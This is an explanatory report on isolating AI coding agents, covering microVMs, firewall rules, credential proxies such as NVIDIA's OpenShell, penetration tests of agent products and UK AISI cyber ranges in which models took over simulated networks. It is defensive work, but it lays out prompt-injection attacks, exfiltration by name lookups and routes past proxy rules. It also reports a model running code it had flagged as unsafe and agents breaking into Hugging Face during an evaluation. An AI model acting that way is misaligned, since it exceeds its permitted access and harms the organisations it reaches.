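These scores measure convenience. None of the tests involved an attempt to break out, and SideKernel has not had a formal security review. Prasakis designed and ran the tests and also built one of the products, though setting the pass criteria in advance left less room for favouritism.

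The total weights every test equally, which hides a difference that matters for lateral movement. SideKernel was the only one of the five that could not restrict the agent to a list of permitted destinations. Docker Sandboxes could, and it alone showed which domains the agent had looked up. A company choosing between the two joint leaders on security would probably prefer Docker Sandboxes, although its code is closed.

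### How few people use a sandbox

Before building SideKernel, Prasakis surveyed 80 people, 68 of whom used coding agents. Of those 68, 26 (38%) ran their agents in an isolated environment, 7 had stopped doing this and 35 never had. Only 2 of the 26 used a separate machine such as a Mac Mini.

Prasakis thinks the real share of sandbox users is probably well below 38%, because the sample leaned towards people who know about security. A third of the agent users worked in cybersecurity, and Prasakis recruited respondents through professional contacts, a start-up community in Zurich and Georgia Tech's online channels. The survey may also have missed some sandbox users, though this error would be smaller. Seven of the 35 who said they had never used an isolated environment considered their coding agent's built-in sandboxing sufficient, so some of them may have had it running.

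The answers only partly support Prasakis's view that inconvenience explains low adoption. Of the 35 people who had never used a sandbox, 21 had never considered it and only 4 had looked into it and found it too difficult. Inconvenience seems to matter more once people have tried one, since 6 of the 7 who had stopped using one said the security benefit wasn't worth the effort. The groups are too small for firm conclusions, but a company that wants its agents isolated should probably make isolation the default, because many employees will never think to choose it.

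### An AgentCore session in the cloud

With a cloud service, the company can make that choice once for everyone. Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Runtime, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), hosts agents that companies build themselves. These agents never run on an employee's computer, so an intruder who broke out of the virtual machine would not end up on a laptop full of documents.

According to AWS's *Use isolated sessions for agents*, a company's application gives each conversation an ID. The first request with a new ID starts a microVM with its own processor capacity, memory and file system. Later requests with the same ID go to the same microVM, so the agent can continue where it left off. By default, AWS destroys the microVM and clears its memory after 15 minutes without activity, or after eight hours even if the session is still active.

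Companies can shorten both limits, and one configuration in AWS's documentation uses 5 and 30 minutes. The eight-hour limit is more dependable against an intruder because the agent's own code reports whether it is still doing background work, so compromised code could keep the session from appearing idle.

AWS relies on the company's application to send each user's requests under the right session ID, and does not check which user a session belongs to. If a programming error gives two users the same ID, their requests go to the same microVM, where the hypervisor does not protect them from each other.

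### What remains after the microVM is gone

Microsoft recommends rebuilding OpenClaw machines on a schedule; a short-lived host is replaced automatically. An intruder's programs and altered settings disappear with the microVM. But the intruder can still do a lot in eight hours, and the next request with the same ID starts a new microVM in the same session.

Whether the intruder's files return with it depends on the storage the company has attached. AWS's *File system configurations for AgentCore Runtime* describes two kinds. If the company has attached neither, everything on the disk is lost.

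Session storage is a folder that only one session can open. AWS copies its contents to permanent storage while the agent works and restores them when the session resumes. A coding agent can therefore keep its project and installed packages, but anything an intruder has hidden among them is kept too. AWS empties the folder if nobody uses the session for 14 days or if the company updates the agent to a new version. Releasing a new version after an incident therefore quickly clears every session's folder.

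The company can instead attach its own file system, an option AWS announced in May in *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Runtime now supports bring-your-own file system* (2026). AgentCore mounts it in every session of that agent, and other agents and applications can use it at the same time. An intruder in one microVM could then leave a doctored file for an agent in another to open, without exploiting a flaw in either kernel. Updating the agent does not clear these files. AWS suggests this storage for shared tool libraries, among other uses. The company can make those libraries read-only, so that a compromised agent can use the tools but not alter them.

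AgentCore also has a newer option, called instances, that does not use these microVMs. According to AWS's *Runtime Instances and capacity providers*, it runs agents on servers in the customer's own AWS account, with a different security model. In an example from InfoQ (2026), several specialised agents work in one shared folder of code, tests and documentation. Every agent using such a folder is exposed to anything an intruder puts in it, so a company should check which option its developers have chosen before relying on the separation between sessions.

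### Credentials inside the microVM

Programs on a cloud machine usually get their settings from a metadata service at a fixed address that only the machine itself can reach. In many cases, the service also provides temporary credentials for other cloud services, so programmers don't have to store passwords in their code.

AWS's *Security best practices for AgentCore Runtime* warns that any code in the microVM can obtain the agent's credentials from this service. The agent needs them to call other AWS services, so AWS advises companies to limit what the credentials permit. AgentCore's command-line tool can generate permissions automatically, but AWS describes these as broad and unsuitable for live systems.

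Under the same guidance, AWS maintains the separation between microVMs, while the customer is responsible for the agent's code, permissions, network rules and defences against prompt injection. That makes the customer responsible for guarding against an intruder who stays inside the microVM but uses its credentials to empty a database.

### Why a separate kernel does not close the network

The hypervisor protects the host's memory and files from the virtual machine, but it restricts which other computers the virtual machine can contact only if someone configures it to.

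On a laptop, SideKernel leaves the same gap as UiPath's design, because an intruder can try to reach the employee's office servers without escaping the virtual machine. SideKernel uses network address translation (NAT), so the Mac forwards the microVM's traffic under its own address and the office firewall treats the two alike. Until the developer cuts off the network, nothing in SideKernel prevents this.

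In the cloud, the result depends on how the company connects the agent. AWS's *Network connectivity patterns for agents deployed on Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Runtime* sets out four arrangements:

1. By default, requests reach the agent over the public internet, and the agent's own traffic goes out the same way. It has no private connection to the company's network.
2. The company can connect the agent to its private cloud network. The agent can then reach internal databases and, where the company has linked them, systems in its own buildings. Requests still arrive over the internet.
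3. The company can add a policy that refuses requests from the internet and accepts them only from its own network.
4. The company can remove the internet route altogether and give the agent private connections to the AWS services it needs.

All four setups use the same microVM. AWS presents them as progressively stricter, and each is less exposed to the internet than the last, but the second gives an intruder a path to internal systems that the first does not. Even in the fourth, which AWS describes as complete isolation, the agent can reach private databases. A company that moves its agent onto a private network for safety therefore needs tight outbound rules from the same day.

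AWS's *Configure Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Runtime and tools for VPC* shows what such a rule looks like. An agent that uses a MySQL database may open connections to that database on one port, 3306. It needs no rule for incoming connections, because the firewall lets the replies through. Agents with the same configuration share network connections, and AWS attaches the rules to those connections, so agents that need different limits need separate configurations.

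### A small set of rules

A company wants to run a coding agent in a microVM on its private network. The agent needs to reach its model provider and one public site that hosts code. It also needs a resolver, a server that turns names such as example.com into numerical addresses. The company's resolver is at 10.0.0.2. A firewall outside the microVM checks each new connection against the rules below in order and applies the first that matches.

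| Order | Rule | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Allow name lookups to 10.0.0.2 | The company's resolver |
| 2 | Refuse name lookups to any other address | Resolvers the company does not control |
| 3 | Refuse 169.254.0.0/16 | Local service addresses, including the usual metadata address, 169.254.169.254 |
| 4 | Refuse 10.0.0.0/8, 172.16.0.0/12 and 192.168.0.0/16 | The address ranges reserved for private networks |
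| 5 | Allow encrypted web connections to the two listed sites | The model provider and the code host |
| 6 | Refuse and record everything else | All other destinations |

When the agent calls its model, rule 1 permits the lookup and rule 5 permits the connection. If an intruder tries to reach a file server at 10.0.4.20, rule 4 blocks the attempt. Rule 3 blocks requests to the metadata service for credentials. Rule 6 blocks attempts to send files to an unfamiliar website and logs them for the security team.

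Rules 3 and 4 matter even though rule 6 would refuse the same connections, because rule 5 lists sites by name, and whoever controls a name can change the address behind it. If one of the listed names began to point to 10.0.4.20, rule 4 would refuse the connection before the firewall reached rule 5. The two rules would also protect the office if somebody later widened rule 5 to the whole web.

Name lookups need their own control because they can carry data out. An intruder can put stolen text into the name it looks up, and an ordinary resolver will forward the lookup to whoever runs that domain. Rule 1 doesn't stop this by itself, so the company also has to set its resolver to answer only for the two listed sites.

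The order of the rules also matters. Rule 1 has to come first because rule 4 refuses a range that includes the resolver's address. If the agent later needs an internal database, the administrator should add a rule above rule 4 for that one address and port. Deleting rule 4 and widening rule 5 would also let the agent reach the database, but it would open the rest of the office network to an intruder. The company should write equivalent rules for IPv6, the newer address system, or turn IPv6 off for this machine.

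A brief from Aviatrix, which sells cloud network security, proposes a similar list for AgentCore. The list allows approved destinations, blocks lookups through outside resolvers, then blocks and logs everything else. Someone could bypass it by starting another copy of the agent in AgentCore's default public mode, where none of the company's network rules apply, so the brief also recommends a permission policy that blocks the creation of agents in that mode.

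On AgentCore, a company can't simply copy rule 3, because the agent may need the credentials that the metadata service provides. The company has to limit those credentials instead. The rules also filter traffic by destination, not content. The code host accepts uploads from anyone with an account, so an intruder could still send stolen files there over a connection that rule 5 permits.

### Cloud desktops and the company directory

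Some work needs a desktop, for example when an agent can only operate an old business application by clicking through its windows. Microsoft's Windows 365 for Agents provides virtual Windows desktops, called Cloud PCs. An agent checks one out from a pool and returns it after use. Microsoft then destroys the session's credentials and resets the desktop to its original state.

Microsoft joins these Cloud PCs to Entra, its directory of a company's users, groups and devices, and gives each agent an account separate from any employee's. This lets administrators trace each action to a particular agent and block an agent they don't trust. Microsoft also ties the session's tokens to the Cloud PC, so a stolen copy won't work on another computer.

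However, an intruder who controls the agent during a session doesn't need to copy the tokens, because they can use the agent's single sign-on to reach company applications and data. Joining the desktop to the directory therefore restores some of the access that a separate machine was meant to remove. As with a rebuilt OpenClaw machine, the reset doesn't reverse changes made in those applications.

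To limit the damage, Microsoft bars agent accounts from having passwords or holding privileged administrator roles, and it blocks some of the most powerful directory permissions even if an administrator tries to grant them. The accounts can still list users and groups more freely than a guest can, which would help an intruder find targets. They can also join groups and inherit the groups' access.

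That inheritance can happen by accident. Many companies use dynamic groups, which add every account that matches a rule. *Microsoft Entra agent users can join your dynamic groups* (2026) reports a test of a common rule meant to include all of a company's members. The rule also matched an agent account created minutes earlier, so an agent could gain access to applications or shared files through a rule written before the company had any agents. Adding one condition to the rule excluded the agent and kept the human user.

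Companies create agent identities from a template called a blueprint. According to Compass Security (2026), the blueprint holds the credentials the agents use to log in. An intruder who steals those credentials may be able to act as every agent made from the blueprint, and resetting a single Cloud PC would not help.

Not every agent needs to be in the company directory. Neowin's *Microsoft announces a new version of Windows 365 Cloud PCs* reports that the agent company Manus uses Cloud PCs that are not joined to a company domain. An agent that only reads public websites could use one too. Choosing the network is a separate decision. Microsoft's *Windows 365 architecture* explains that Windows 365 can connect desktops either to a network that Microsoft hosts or to the customer's own. On the customer's network, a Cloud PC may have a route to servers in the office, and resetting the PC after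 every session does not close that route.

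## A proxy that holds the credentials: Anthropic's deployment guide and NVIDIA's OpenShell

AgentCore's microVMs and Microsoft's Cloud PCs both leave working credentials within an intruder's reach. A company can avoid this by keeping the credentials behind a proxy. The agent host then holds no real credentials and has no network connection of its own. It can only send requests to the proxy, which checks each one and adds any password or token the request needs.

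SideKernel does this only for the Claude login. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* explains how a company can do it for every service an agent uses. NVIDIA's OpenShell is a ready-made, open-source system built on the same idea.

### Cutting the host off

Anthropic wrote its guide for companies that run Claude Code or build agents with its software kit. In the container version, the company starts the container with networking switched off, so even name lookups fail. The container connects to the proxy, which runs outside it, through a Unix socket, a file that two programs on one computer can use to exchange data. A virtual machine can be set up the same way, with no network card and a virtual socket to the proxy. In a cloud, the company puts the agent on a private network with no internet route and blocks all outbound connections except those to the proxy.

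Removing the network makes the proxy unavoidable. Programs usually get a proxy's address from a setting that they can ignore, and Node.js, a common system for running JavaScript, ignores it by default for some requests. Those requests would bypass the proxy on an ordinary host, but they fail on a host with no network.

The company also has to keep credentials out of the files it gives the agent. Anthropic warns that even a read-only copy of a code folder can expose them, and lists files that commonly contain them, such as `.env` files, which often hold database passwords. An intruder who finds a password there can use it wherever the database accepts it, and the proxy offers no protection against this.

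### One request for a code repository

Suppose an employee asks an agent to fix a bug in a private repository on GitHub. The agent first has to download the code. In OpenShell, the agent runs in a sandbox, which may be a container or a virtual machine, and a separate program called the supervisor acts as its proxy. NVIDIA's *Architecture* describes the path of a request:

1. The agent runs the program git, which tries to connect to github.com. Where the GitHub token would normally be, the sandbox has a placeholder, a string that is useless to GitHub.
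2. OpenShell's software in the sandbox intercepts the attempt, identifies the program that made it and passes the request to the supervisor.
3. The supervisor checks whether the policy allows that program to contact that site. It can also check the method (roughly, whether the request reads or changes something) and the path, which shows the repository concerned.
4. If the policy also allows the token at that address, the supervisor puts the real token in place of the placeholder.
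5. The supervisor connects to GitHub, forwards the request, relays the reply and logs the decision.

NVIDIA's *Providers* stresses that permission to contact a site and permission to use a token there are separate. OpenShell's built-in GitHub profile limits the token to github.com and api.github.com. If an intruder tries to send the placeholder to another site, the supervisor refuses the request, even if the agent is allowed to contact that site.

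An intruder who controls the sandbox can start the same request. The table shows what they get from it.

| Stage | What the intruder gains | What the intruder lacks |
|---|---|---|
| The program makes a request | The ability to ask for anything the agent could | The real token |
| The request goes to the supervisor | A way to send it traffic | Any other route to the network |
| The supervisor checks the rules | Every action the rules permit | Other sites, and other actions where the rules limit them |
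| The supervisor adds the token | The use of the token for that request | A copy to use later or elsewhere |
| The supervisor forwards and logs it | GitHub's reply, including private code | Access to the supervisor's log to erase the entry |

The main benefit is that the agent has no copy of the real credential to steal. Intruders can use a stolen token from any computer, as they did in the Salesloft Drift breach in August 2025, but a placeholder works only through the supervisor. In the earlier example of the cloud storage token, a proxy would stop the intruder from using the token at home, but not from reading the stored documents through the proxy while they still controlled the agent.

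### Reading encrypted requests

The proxy has to read a request to check its path or insert a token, but most web traffic is encrypted between the program and the site. An ordinary proxy can read the site's name but not the request.

Anthropic describes two solutions. The company can give the agent a custom tool that runs outside the host. When the agent tells the tool to fetch a repository, for example, the tool makes its own authenticated connection, so no proxy has to decrypt the traffic, but somebody has to provide a tool for each service. The other solution is a proxy that decrypts each request, checks it and encrypts it again. The company has to install the proxy's certificate on the agent host so that programs there accept the proxy in place of the real site. OpenShell does this automatically, with a new certificate authority for each sandbox.

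A proxy that doesn't decrypt traffic has to rely on the site name that the program gives it. Anthropic's lightweight sandbox works this way by default, and the company warns that code inside it may bypass the list of permitted sites with domain fronting. In domain fronting, a connection names a permitted site in the unencrypted part and another site in the encrypted part. OpenShell normally decrypts the request and requires the two names to match.

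### Writing the rules

An OpenShell policy is a text file. According to NVIDIA's *Customize Sandbox Policies*, each block of network rules lists destinations and the programs that may use them, and a connection must match both a destination and a program in the same block. An administrator can change these rules while the sandbox is running, but changing the rules for files and processes requires creating a new sandbox.

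NVIDIA's *Grant GitHub Push Access to a Sandboxed Agent* works through an example in which the agent can read from GitHub but its first attempt to upload a file fails. The log shows a request to write to the repository and the rule that refused it. The user then adds rules for one repository, including these three for git:

| Method | End of the path | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| GET | `info/refs` | Listing branches before a download or upload |
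| POST | `git-upload-pack` | Downloading code |
| POST | `git-receive-pack` | Uploading code |

The rules need to specify the path as well as the method, because git uses POST for both downloading and uploading. "Upload" in the second path means that the server sends the data. Leaving out the last rule makes git's access read-only. A firewall that filters by site name can't distinguish reading from writing, or the company's repository from one that an intruder has opened on the same site. The second limitation was the gap in the firewall example for microVMs.

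The list of programs is a weaker barrier, because an intruder who can run commands can usually run a permitted program such as git. OpenShell does record a fingerprint of each permitted program at first use, so an intruder can't replace git with their own software and inherit its access.

OpenShell also includes a policy prover, which uses formal logic to work out what a proposed rule would allow. If an agent requests a rule that would let it use a credential at a new site, or use a new method at an existing one, the prover flags the change and a person has to review it. This check is useful because a rule's effect is often hard to see from reading the policy file.

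### What each system denies by default

Anthropic's guide describes parts that a company assembles, while OpenShell comes with its own policy format and defaults.

| | Anthropic's guide | OpenShell |
|---|---|---|
| Where the network rules apply | At a proxy outside the agent's container or virtual machine | At the supervisor, outside the agent's sandbox |
| How the company writes them | In the format of the proxy it chooses, such as Envoy or Squid | In OpenShell's policy file |
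| Default | No direct network in the hardened examples; the company decides what the proxy allows | No destination unless the policy lists it |
| Credentials | The proxy or an outside tool adds them | The supervisor swaps them for placeholders |

OpenShell's defaults are less strict once a site is on the list. According to NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance*, an entry that doesn't specify a type of traffic to inspect permits any method and path. Even when an administrator adds detailed rules, OpenShell starts in audit mode, which records forbidden requests but still forwards them. NVIDIA recommends starting this way to avoid breaking the agent's work, then switching to enforcement. If a company forgets to switch, a compromised agent can keep making requests that the rules forbid.

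OpenShell always refuses the local range that includes the usual cloud metadata address. It also refuses private addresses in many cases, but allows them when the policy names a site exactly. The company should therefore still apply the microVM example's firewall rule against private ranges to the supervisor's own traffic.

NVIDIA's GitHub tutorial shows how easily gaps appear. It tells the user to create a classic GitHub token, a type that can open all of a person's repositories, and paste it into the conversation with the agent. The agent then has the real token, so the placeholder no longer protects it. The finished policy also has a separate block for installing Python packages, which lists GitHub's sites without any request rules. As written, that block seems to let Python programs send GitHub any request, including one for another repository. A company that copied the example would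 probably think it had limited the agent to one repository when it hadn't.

### Why the rules must sit outside the model

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) argues against relying on instructions that tell the model which sites and actions are forbidden. An instruction such as "never send files to strangers" works only while the model follows it. The paper compares the model to an untrusted user and the software around it to an operating system's kernel. The kernel checks each attempt to open another user's files, because somebody may trick a user into running a malicious program.

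They tested the argument with 16 attacks on four agents. In each attack, someone either messaged the agent or supplied a malicious skill. They reset a virtual machine before each run, watched the system from its kernel and counted an attack as successful if it reached its goal within three tries. OpenClaw failed all 16 tests, while NemoClaw, which runs OpenClaw inside OpenShell, failed 11.

The five attacks NemoClaw stopped were attempts to steal credentials from the home folder, read secrets from the agent's environment, change the agent's code, change its settings and fetch an arbitrary web page. Most of these matter directly for lateral movement. NemoClaw was the only one of the four agents to block the web request. The test comes close to comparing one agent with and without an outer boundary, but the two versions used different chat services. NVIDIA has also changed OpenShell substantially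 since the test.

The choice of model mattered. The main tests used an open model from the Qwen family. With GPT-5.5, only 5 of the 16 attacks worked against OpenClaw, although the researchers did not try rewording the ones that failed. A more careful model is worth having, but the attacks that still worked support the case for a boundary that does not depend on the model.

### Moving the control loop off the host

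The control loop is the program that calls the model, reads its reply and starts the next command. In Anthropic's guide, it runs inside the same container or virtual machine as the commands. An intruder there can tamper with the loop and any approval checks or records it keeps, but not with the proxy.

A company can put the loop on a different machine and use the agent host only to run commands. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* describes a hosted service, Claude Managed Agents, that works this way. Its loop logs every model call, command and result, and sends commands to a sandbox that holds no credentials. OpenAI adopted the same split in April 2026, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI updates Agents SDK, adds sandbox for safer code execution* (2026). In OpenAI's *Sandbox Agents*, approvals and audit logs stay with the loop, while the sandbox gets files and narrow credentials.

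The design has practical advantages that may persuade companies more than the security does. The model can start work before a container is ready, and if the container crashes, the loop can continue in a new one.

For the repository request, the loop could use a tool outside the sandbox to download the code and place it inside, where the agent would only edit and test it. An intruder in the sandbox would then have neither the token nor a way to use it directly. But the output of each command goes back to the model, so the intruder could plant instructions in a test report to get the model to call the download tool again for another repository. The company therefore has to check the loop's tool calls as strictly as it would check requests at a proxy.

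Companies can also keep the sandbox on their own network. VentureBeat's *Claude agents can finally connect to enterprise APIs without leaking credentials* reports that Anthropic offers this for Managed Agents. Commands run inside the company's perimeter, while Anthropic runs the agent loop. This may suit a company that doesn't want its files to leave, but an intruder in the sandbox might reach internal servers. The company therefore needs the same connection rules as for any other agent host.

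### Harmful requests that the rules permit

A proxy can check what a request does, but it can't determine whether the request came from an employee's task or an intruder's instruction. This makes the proxy another confused deputy. If the agent is allowed to upload code to a repository, an intruder can use the agent to upload malicious code, and the proxy will add a valid token.

In the tests by Pirch and colleagues, for example, all four agents, including NemoClaw, sent a message to someone the attacker chose. NemoClaw blocked connections to unknown websites, but it needed its chat service, and nothing limited whom it could write to there.

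A narrow token, like the single-repository key Shahine gave an agent, also guards against mistakes in the proxy's rules, because GitHub itself will refuse requests for other repositories. OpenShell can also obtain temporary credentials for some services while keeping the long-lived secret that creates them outside the sandbox.

The company can restrict operations as well as addresses, but this works only if the rules cover every way of carrying out an operation. GitHub, for example, offers programmers two interfaces, REST and GraphQL. In NVIDIA's tutorial, the GraphQL rules forbid deleting a branch, but the REST rules permit every method on the repository's paths, so an intruder could delete a branch through REST. Allowing only the few operations the agent needs is safer than blocking the dangerous ones.

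Human approval is most useful for actions that are rare and hard to undo, such as merging code into the main version. It is less reliable for routine requests, because people tend to approve nearly all of them. When an agent tries to contact an unlisted site, OpenShell blocks the request and lets an operator approve the site. The approval lasts until someone destroys the sandbox, so one careless approval also allows anything an intruder later sends there.

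### Stolen data and permitted sites

Anthropic warns that an agent can send data to any site the proxy allows, and NVIDIA gives the same warning about OpenShell. The risk is greatest at sites where anyone can open an account, like the code host in the microVM example.

How a proxy handles credentials affects whether an intruder can upload data to their own account. Docker's *Credentials* describes a proxy that overwrites the login information in a request with the company's stored credential. If an intruder tries to log in to the same service with their own token, the proxy should replace it, and the upload would go to the company's account. OpenShell replaces only its own placeholders. In NVIDIA's tutorial, a token the user pastes into the conversation works, so an intruder's token presumably would too. OpenShell users therefore depend more on rules that name the permitted repository.

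Even read-only access can leak data, since a program can put stolen text into the address of the page it requests. An intruder can collect that text only if they can see the site's records of requests, so small or unfamiliar sites are riskier to allow than large, established services.

### The proxy as a target

The proxy holds the tokens, reads decrypted traffic and has a network connection, which makes it more valuable to an intruder than the agent host. It also has to process whatever the agent host sends. If a flaw in the proxy lets the intruder run code there, they get everything the design kept from them. Intermediaries do fail, as OpenAI's package service did in July 2026.

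A company can limit the loss by giving each agent its own proxy, as OpenShell usually does. Each sandbox has a supervisor whose access tokens are valid only for that sandbox and that run, so they stop working after a restart. On Kubernetes, a system for managing containers across many machines, one supervisor can serve several sandboxes. This may be easier to run, but an intruder who takes over the shared supervisor could reach the credentials of every agent it serves.

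Separate supervisors still rely on one gateway, the OpenShell component that stores credentials and policies for all the sandboxes. An agent can't contact the gateway directly, so an intruder would first have to take over a supervisor. Even then, the supervisor's token permits only a few actions, such as fetching its own policy and sending logs. But a flaw in the gateway could still expose every sandbox.

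Crashing the supervisor doesn't help an intruder get out, because NVIDIA designed OpenShell to freeze the agent when the connection drops and to shut it down if nobody restores the connection in time.

NVIDIA's *How OpenShell Works* describes an earlier design in which the supervisor ran inside the sandbox with the agent. NVIDIA has since moved it out, but in the Docker version the supervisor and the agent run in two containers that share a kernel, so a kernel flaw could expose the supervisor's tokens. The virtual machine version avoids the shared kernel. In its October 2026 setup guide, NVIDIA still tells OpenShell users to start with a clean computer or virtual machine and to connect only test accounts with minimal permissions.

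## Tests of how far an intruder gets: two agent systems and a simulated company network

Pirch and colleagues tested whether attacks on an agent worked. Two other kinds of test come closer to showing how far an intruder can spread afterwards. Penetration testers at IBM broke into two agent systems and explored what they could reach. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, gave AI models a starting point in simulated company networks and counted how often they took over the networks.

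### IBM's tests of two agent products

A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a system. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes two that the researchers carried out in 2025 on proprietary agent products. They wanted to know whether stricter coding standards and formal reviews had made these products safer than open-source agents.

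The first product is an assistant that helps programmers fix bugs in code on GitHub. A user reports a problem by opening an issue, a note attached to a repository. If the repository's owner adds a special tag, the assistant copies the code to its own server, looks for the cause and suggests a fix. The team attacked a copy of the product in an isolated test environment, with access to its source code and a diagram of its infrastructure. They think a determined attacker could have worked out similar information from outside.

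The testers considered two attackers: an outsider who could only read the code and open issues, and an owner who could also change the code. With only the outsider's access, the testers got the assistant to run commands of their choice by writing an issue, and they could hide the instructions from an owner who read the issue before tagging it. They could also connect the assistant's container to their own server and control the container from there. The container could read internal cloud storage that held copies of other repositories that used the assistant, so an outsider who could open an issue on one project could reach the code of others.

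The second product was part of an AI service and let customers build chatbot agents from ready-made tools. The testers started as ordinary customers. The service deliberately let customers run their own code on its servers, so the testers examined what that code could reach. The developers had imposed few restrictions because they saw the product as a playground and expected customers to add safeguards before using an agent for real work.

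The container could connect to anything on the internet and access sensitive resources on its host. It also held security certificates and the addresses of internal services, which would help an intruder choose the next target. Files stayed on the disk after a session ended, so one customer might find another's data.

The testers could run code by asking the model or by using a tool that bypassed it. When asked, the model identified the code as possibly unsafe, then wrote and ran it anyway. This supports Pirch and colleagues' case for putting the rules outside the model.

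Eykholt and colleagues reached shared storage in the first test, and in the second they found material that could help an intruder spread. They don't report taking over another machine in either test. The tests are good evidence that routes were open, but they don't measure how many machines an intruder would have taken over.

### Privileges, files and outbound connections

Both products let the agent's code run with too many privileges, read files without restriction and connect to the internet. These faults reinforced one another. In the GitHub assistant, the outbound connection gave the testers a convenient way to control the container, and the container's privileges determined what they could read inside it.

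Blocking the outbound connection would have helped, but probably not enough. The assistant posts its answers as GitHub comments, so an intruder might have told it to copy stolen code into one. The more basic error was that a container working on one repository could read copies of other repositories. Moving the assistant to a dedicated host would not have fixed this if that host had kept the same storage access.

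The development teams had relied on other defences. The GitHub team argued that an owner who tagged an issue had consented to everything the agent then did. The team also filtered the agent's commands against lists of permitted and forbidden text, but some permitted commands could start other programs. It assumed the company's cloud was secure enough because ordinary applications had run there without trouble. The monitoring in that cloud did not flag the agent's malicious activity, which came from a trusted internal service instead of an outside address.

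### Which recommendations concern the host, the network and permissions

Eykholt and colleagues recommend sandboxing, finer access control, checks on inputs and outputs, and better logging. The table breaks these into individual measures and matches them to the testers' findings.

| Measure | Concerns | Finding it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Run the agent's code under an unprivileged account in an isolated container, with kernel rules on files and system calls | Host | Access to sensitive host resources |
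| Keep only necessary software in the container and remove leftover secrets | Host | Certificates and internal addresses in the second product |
| Limit what each tool can execute | Host | Permitted commands that could start other programs |
| Filter connections in both directions and allow outbound traffic only to listed destinations | Network | Connections to the testers' own server |
| Decide each tool request by user, repository owner, type of data and current task | Permissions | Access to other repositories' code |
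| Check text entering and leaving the agent | Agent software | Hidden instructions and possible leaks |
| Log the agent's reasoning and actions | Monitoring | Malicious activity that looked internal |

The permissions measure differs from the usual practice of giving each program a role. The assistant has the same role whichever issue it is working on, so a role that covers every repository makes all of them available to whoever writes the issue. A rule based on the current task could limit the assistant to the repository that the issue belongs to.

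The three host measures make it harder for an intruder to escape the container or find anything useful inside it. The network and permission rules matter more for preventing lateral movement. The paper recommends containers, but a company that wants a stronger boundary could apply the same measures inside a microVM.

Two products are too few to show how common these faults are. The researchers also found a related weakness in OpenClaw's code as of February 2026. OpenClaw can change its own program and settings, so a successful prompt injection could make it switch off its security features. Fine-grained permission lists help, but OpenClaw's rules apply at several levels with complicated precedence, and users can easily write a rule that doesn't do what they intended. Eykholt and colleagues want researchers to supply ready-made, hardened sandboxes for developers who are not security experts.

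### AISI's 32-step attack

AISI's simulated networks, called cyber ranges, test lateral movement more directly. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes one called The Last Ones, which has roughly 20 machines in four subnets, or sections. The model starts with access to the network, and a complete attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to controlling all of it. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack.

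Each attempt had a budget of up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes, not login tokens). In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the attack. It averaged 22 steps over ten attempts, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. Its performance was still improving as it approached the limit, so a larger budget would probably have produced more completed attacks.

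AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by May a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and a second range, the industrial network Cooling Tower, in three of ten. In December AISI reported results on Zero Energy, a much better defended network.

| Network | Model | Completed attacks |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 |
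| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 finished runs |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The Last Ones was an easy target in several ways. AISI had deliberately arranged its weaknesses into a chain that led to full control. Nobody was defending the network, and models were not penalized for actions that would normally set off alarms. AISI therefore concluded in April only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them.

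### Zero Energy, the hardest network so far

Zero Energy has no planted route. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it. The security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design.

The network belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive research. It has three separately administered groups of Windows accounts and computers, for corporate work, management and research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists other protections, including a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic and security software on the machines. The models started on a machine with a network connection but no company account, and had to gain administrative control of the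 research group's Windows systems.

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. Its fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra needed a median of 42.6 hours and $429. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs. A model that succeeded only 78% of the time would have a 5% chance of doing that, so GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on this network is probably above 78%, though not necessarily 100%.

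Part of the network's separation did not work as AISI intended. An error in the router's settings let the models make their traffic appear to come from inside the network, so they could reach protected internal services without first taking over the outward-facing machines. The results therefore don't show whether the models could have crossed that boundary if the router had been set up correctly. One wrong setting was enough to let them bypass it, even though specialists had designed and reviewed the network. An ordinary connection test like Shahine's might have missed the error, because the router could still have refused traffic that the same machine sent under its real address.

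Other conditions also favoured the models. The security software ran automatically, but no person or AI system responded to the intrusion. AISI had turned off a Windows feature that helps protect stored credentials because it worked badly in the simulation. The systems lacked recent security updates, and the network was small, with no real users or cloud login service. But Zorz reports that AISI thinks better supporting software, bigger budgets or a human guide could improve the models' results.

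A larger network may not be much harder for an intruder. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez et al., 2026) cites an earlier test on a university network with 8,000 machines, in which ARTEMIS, a system of several AI agents, outperformed nine of the ten human participants.

### When the company's own agent can do the spreading

These results matter for agent hosts because a compromised agent may be able to carry out the lateral movement itself. It already has a command line, access to a model and a place on the company's network. An intruder who takes it over might only have to give it a goal, whereas earlier intruders had to work out each move. An attack may not require an outsider. In the July 2026 incident, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation.

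AISI tested the OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards switched off, which is an important limit on the comparison. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the results do not reflect performance with those safeguards on, as they are in the public version. A hijacked agent using that version might refuse to attack other machines.

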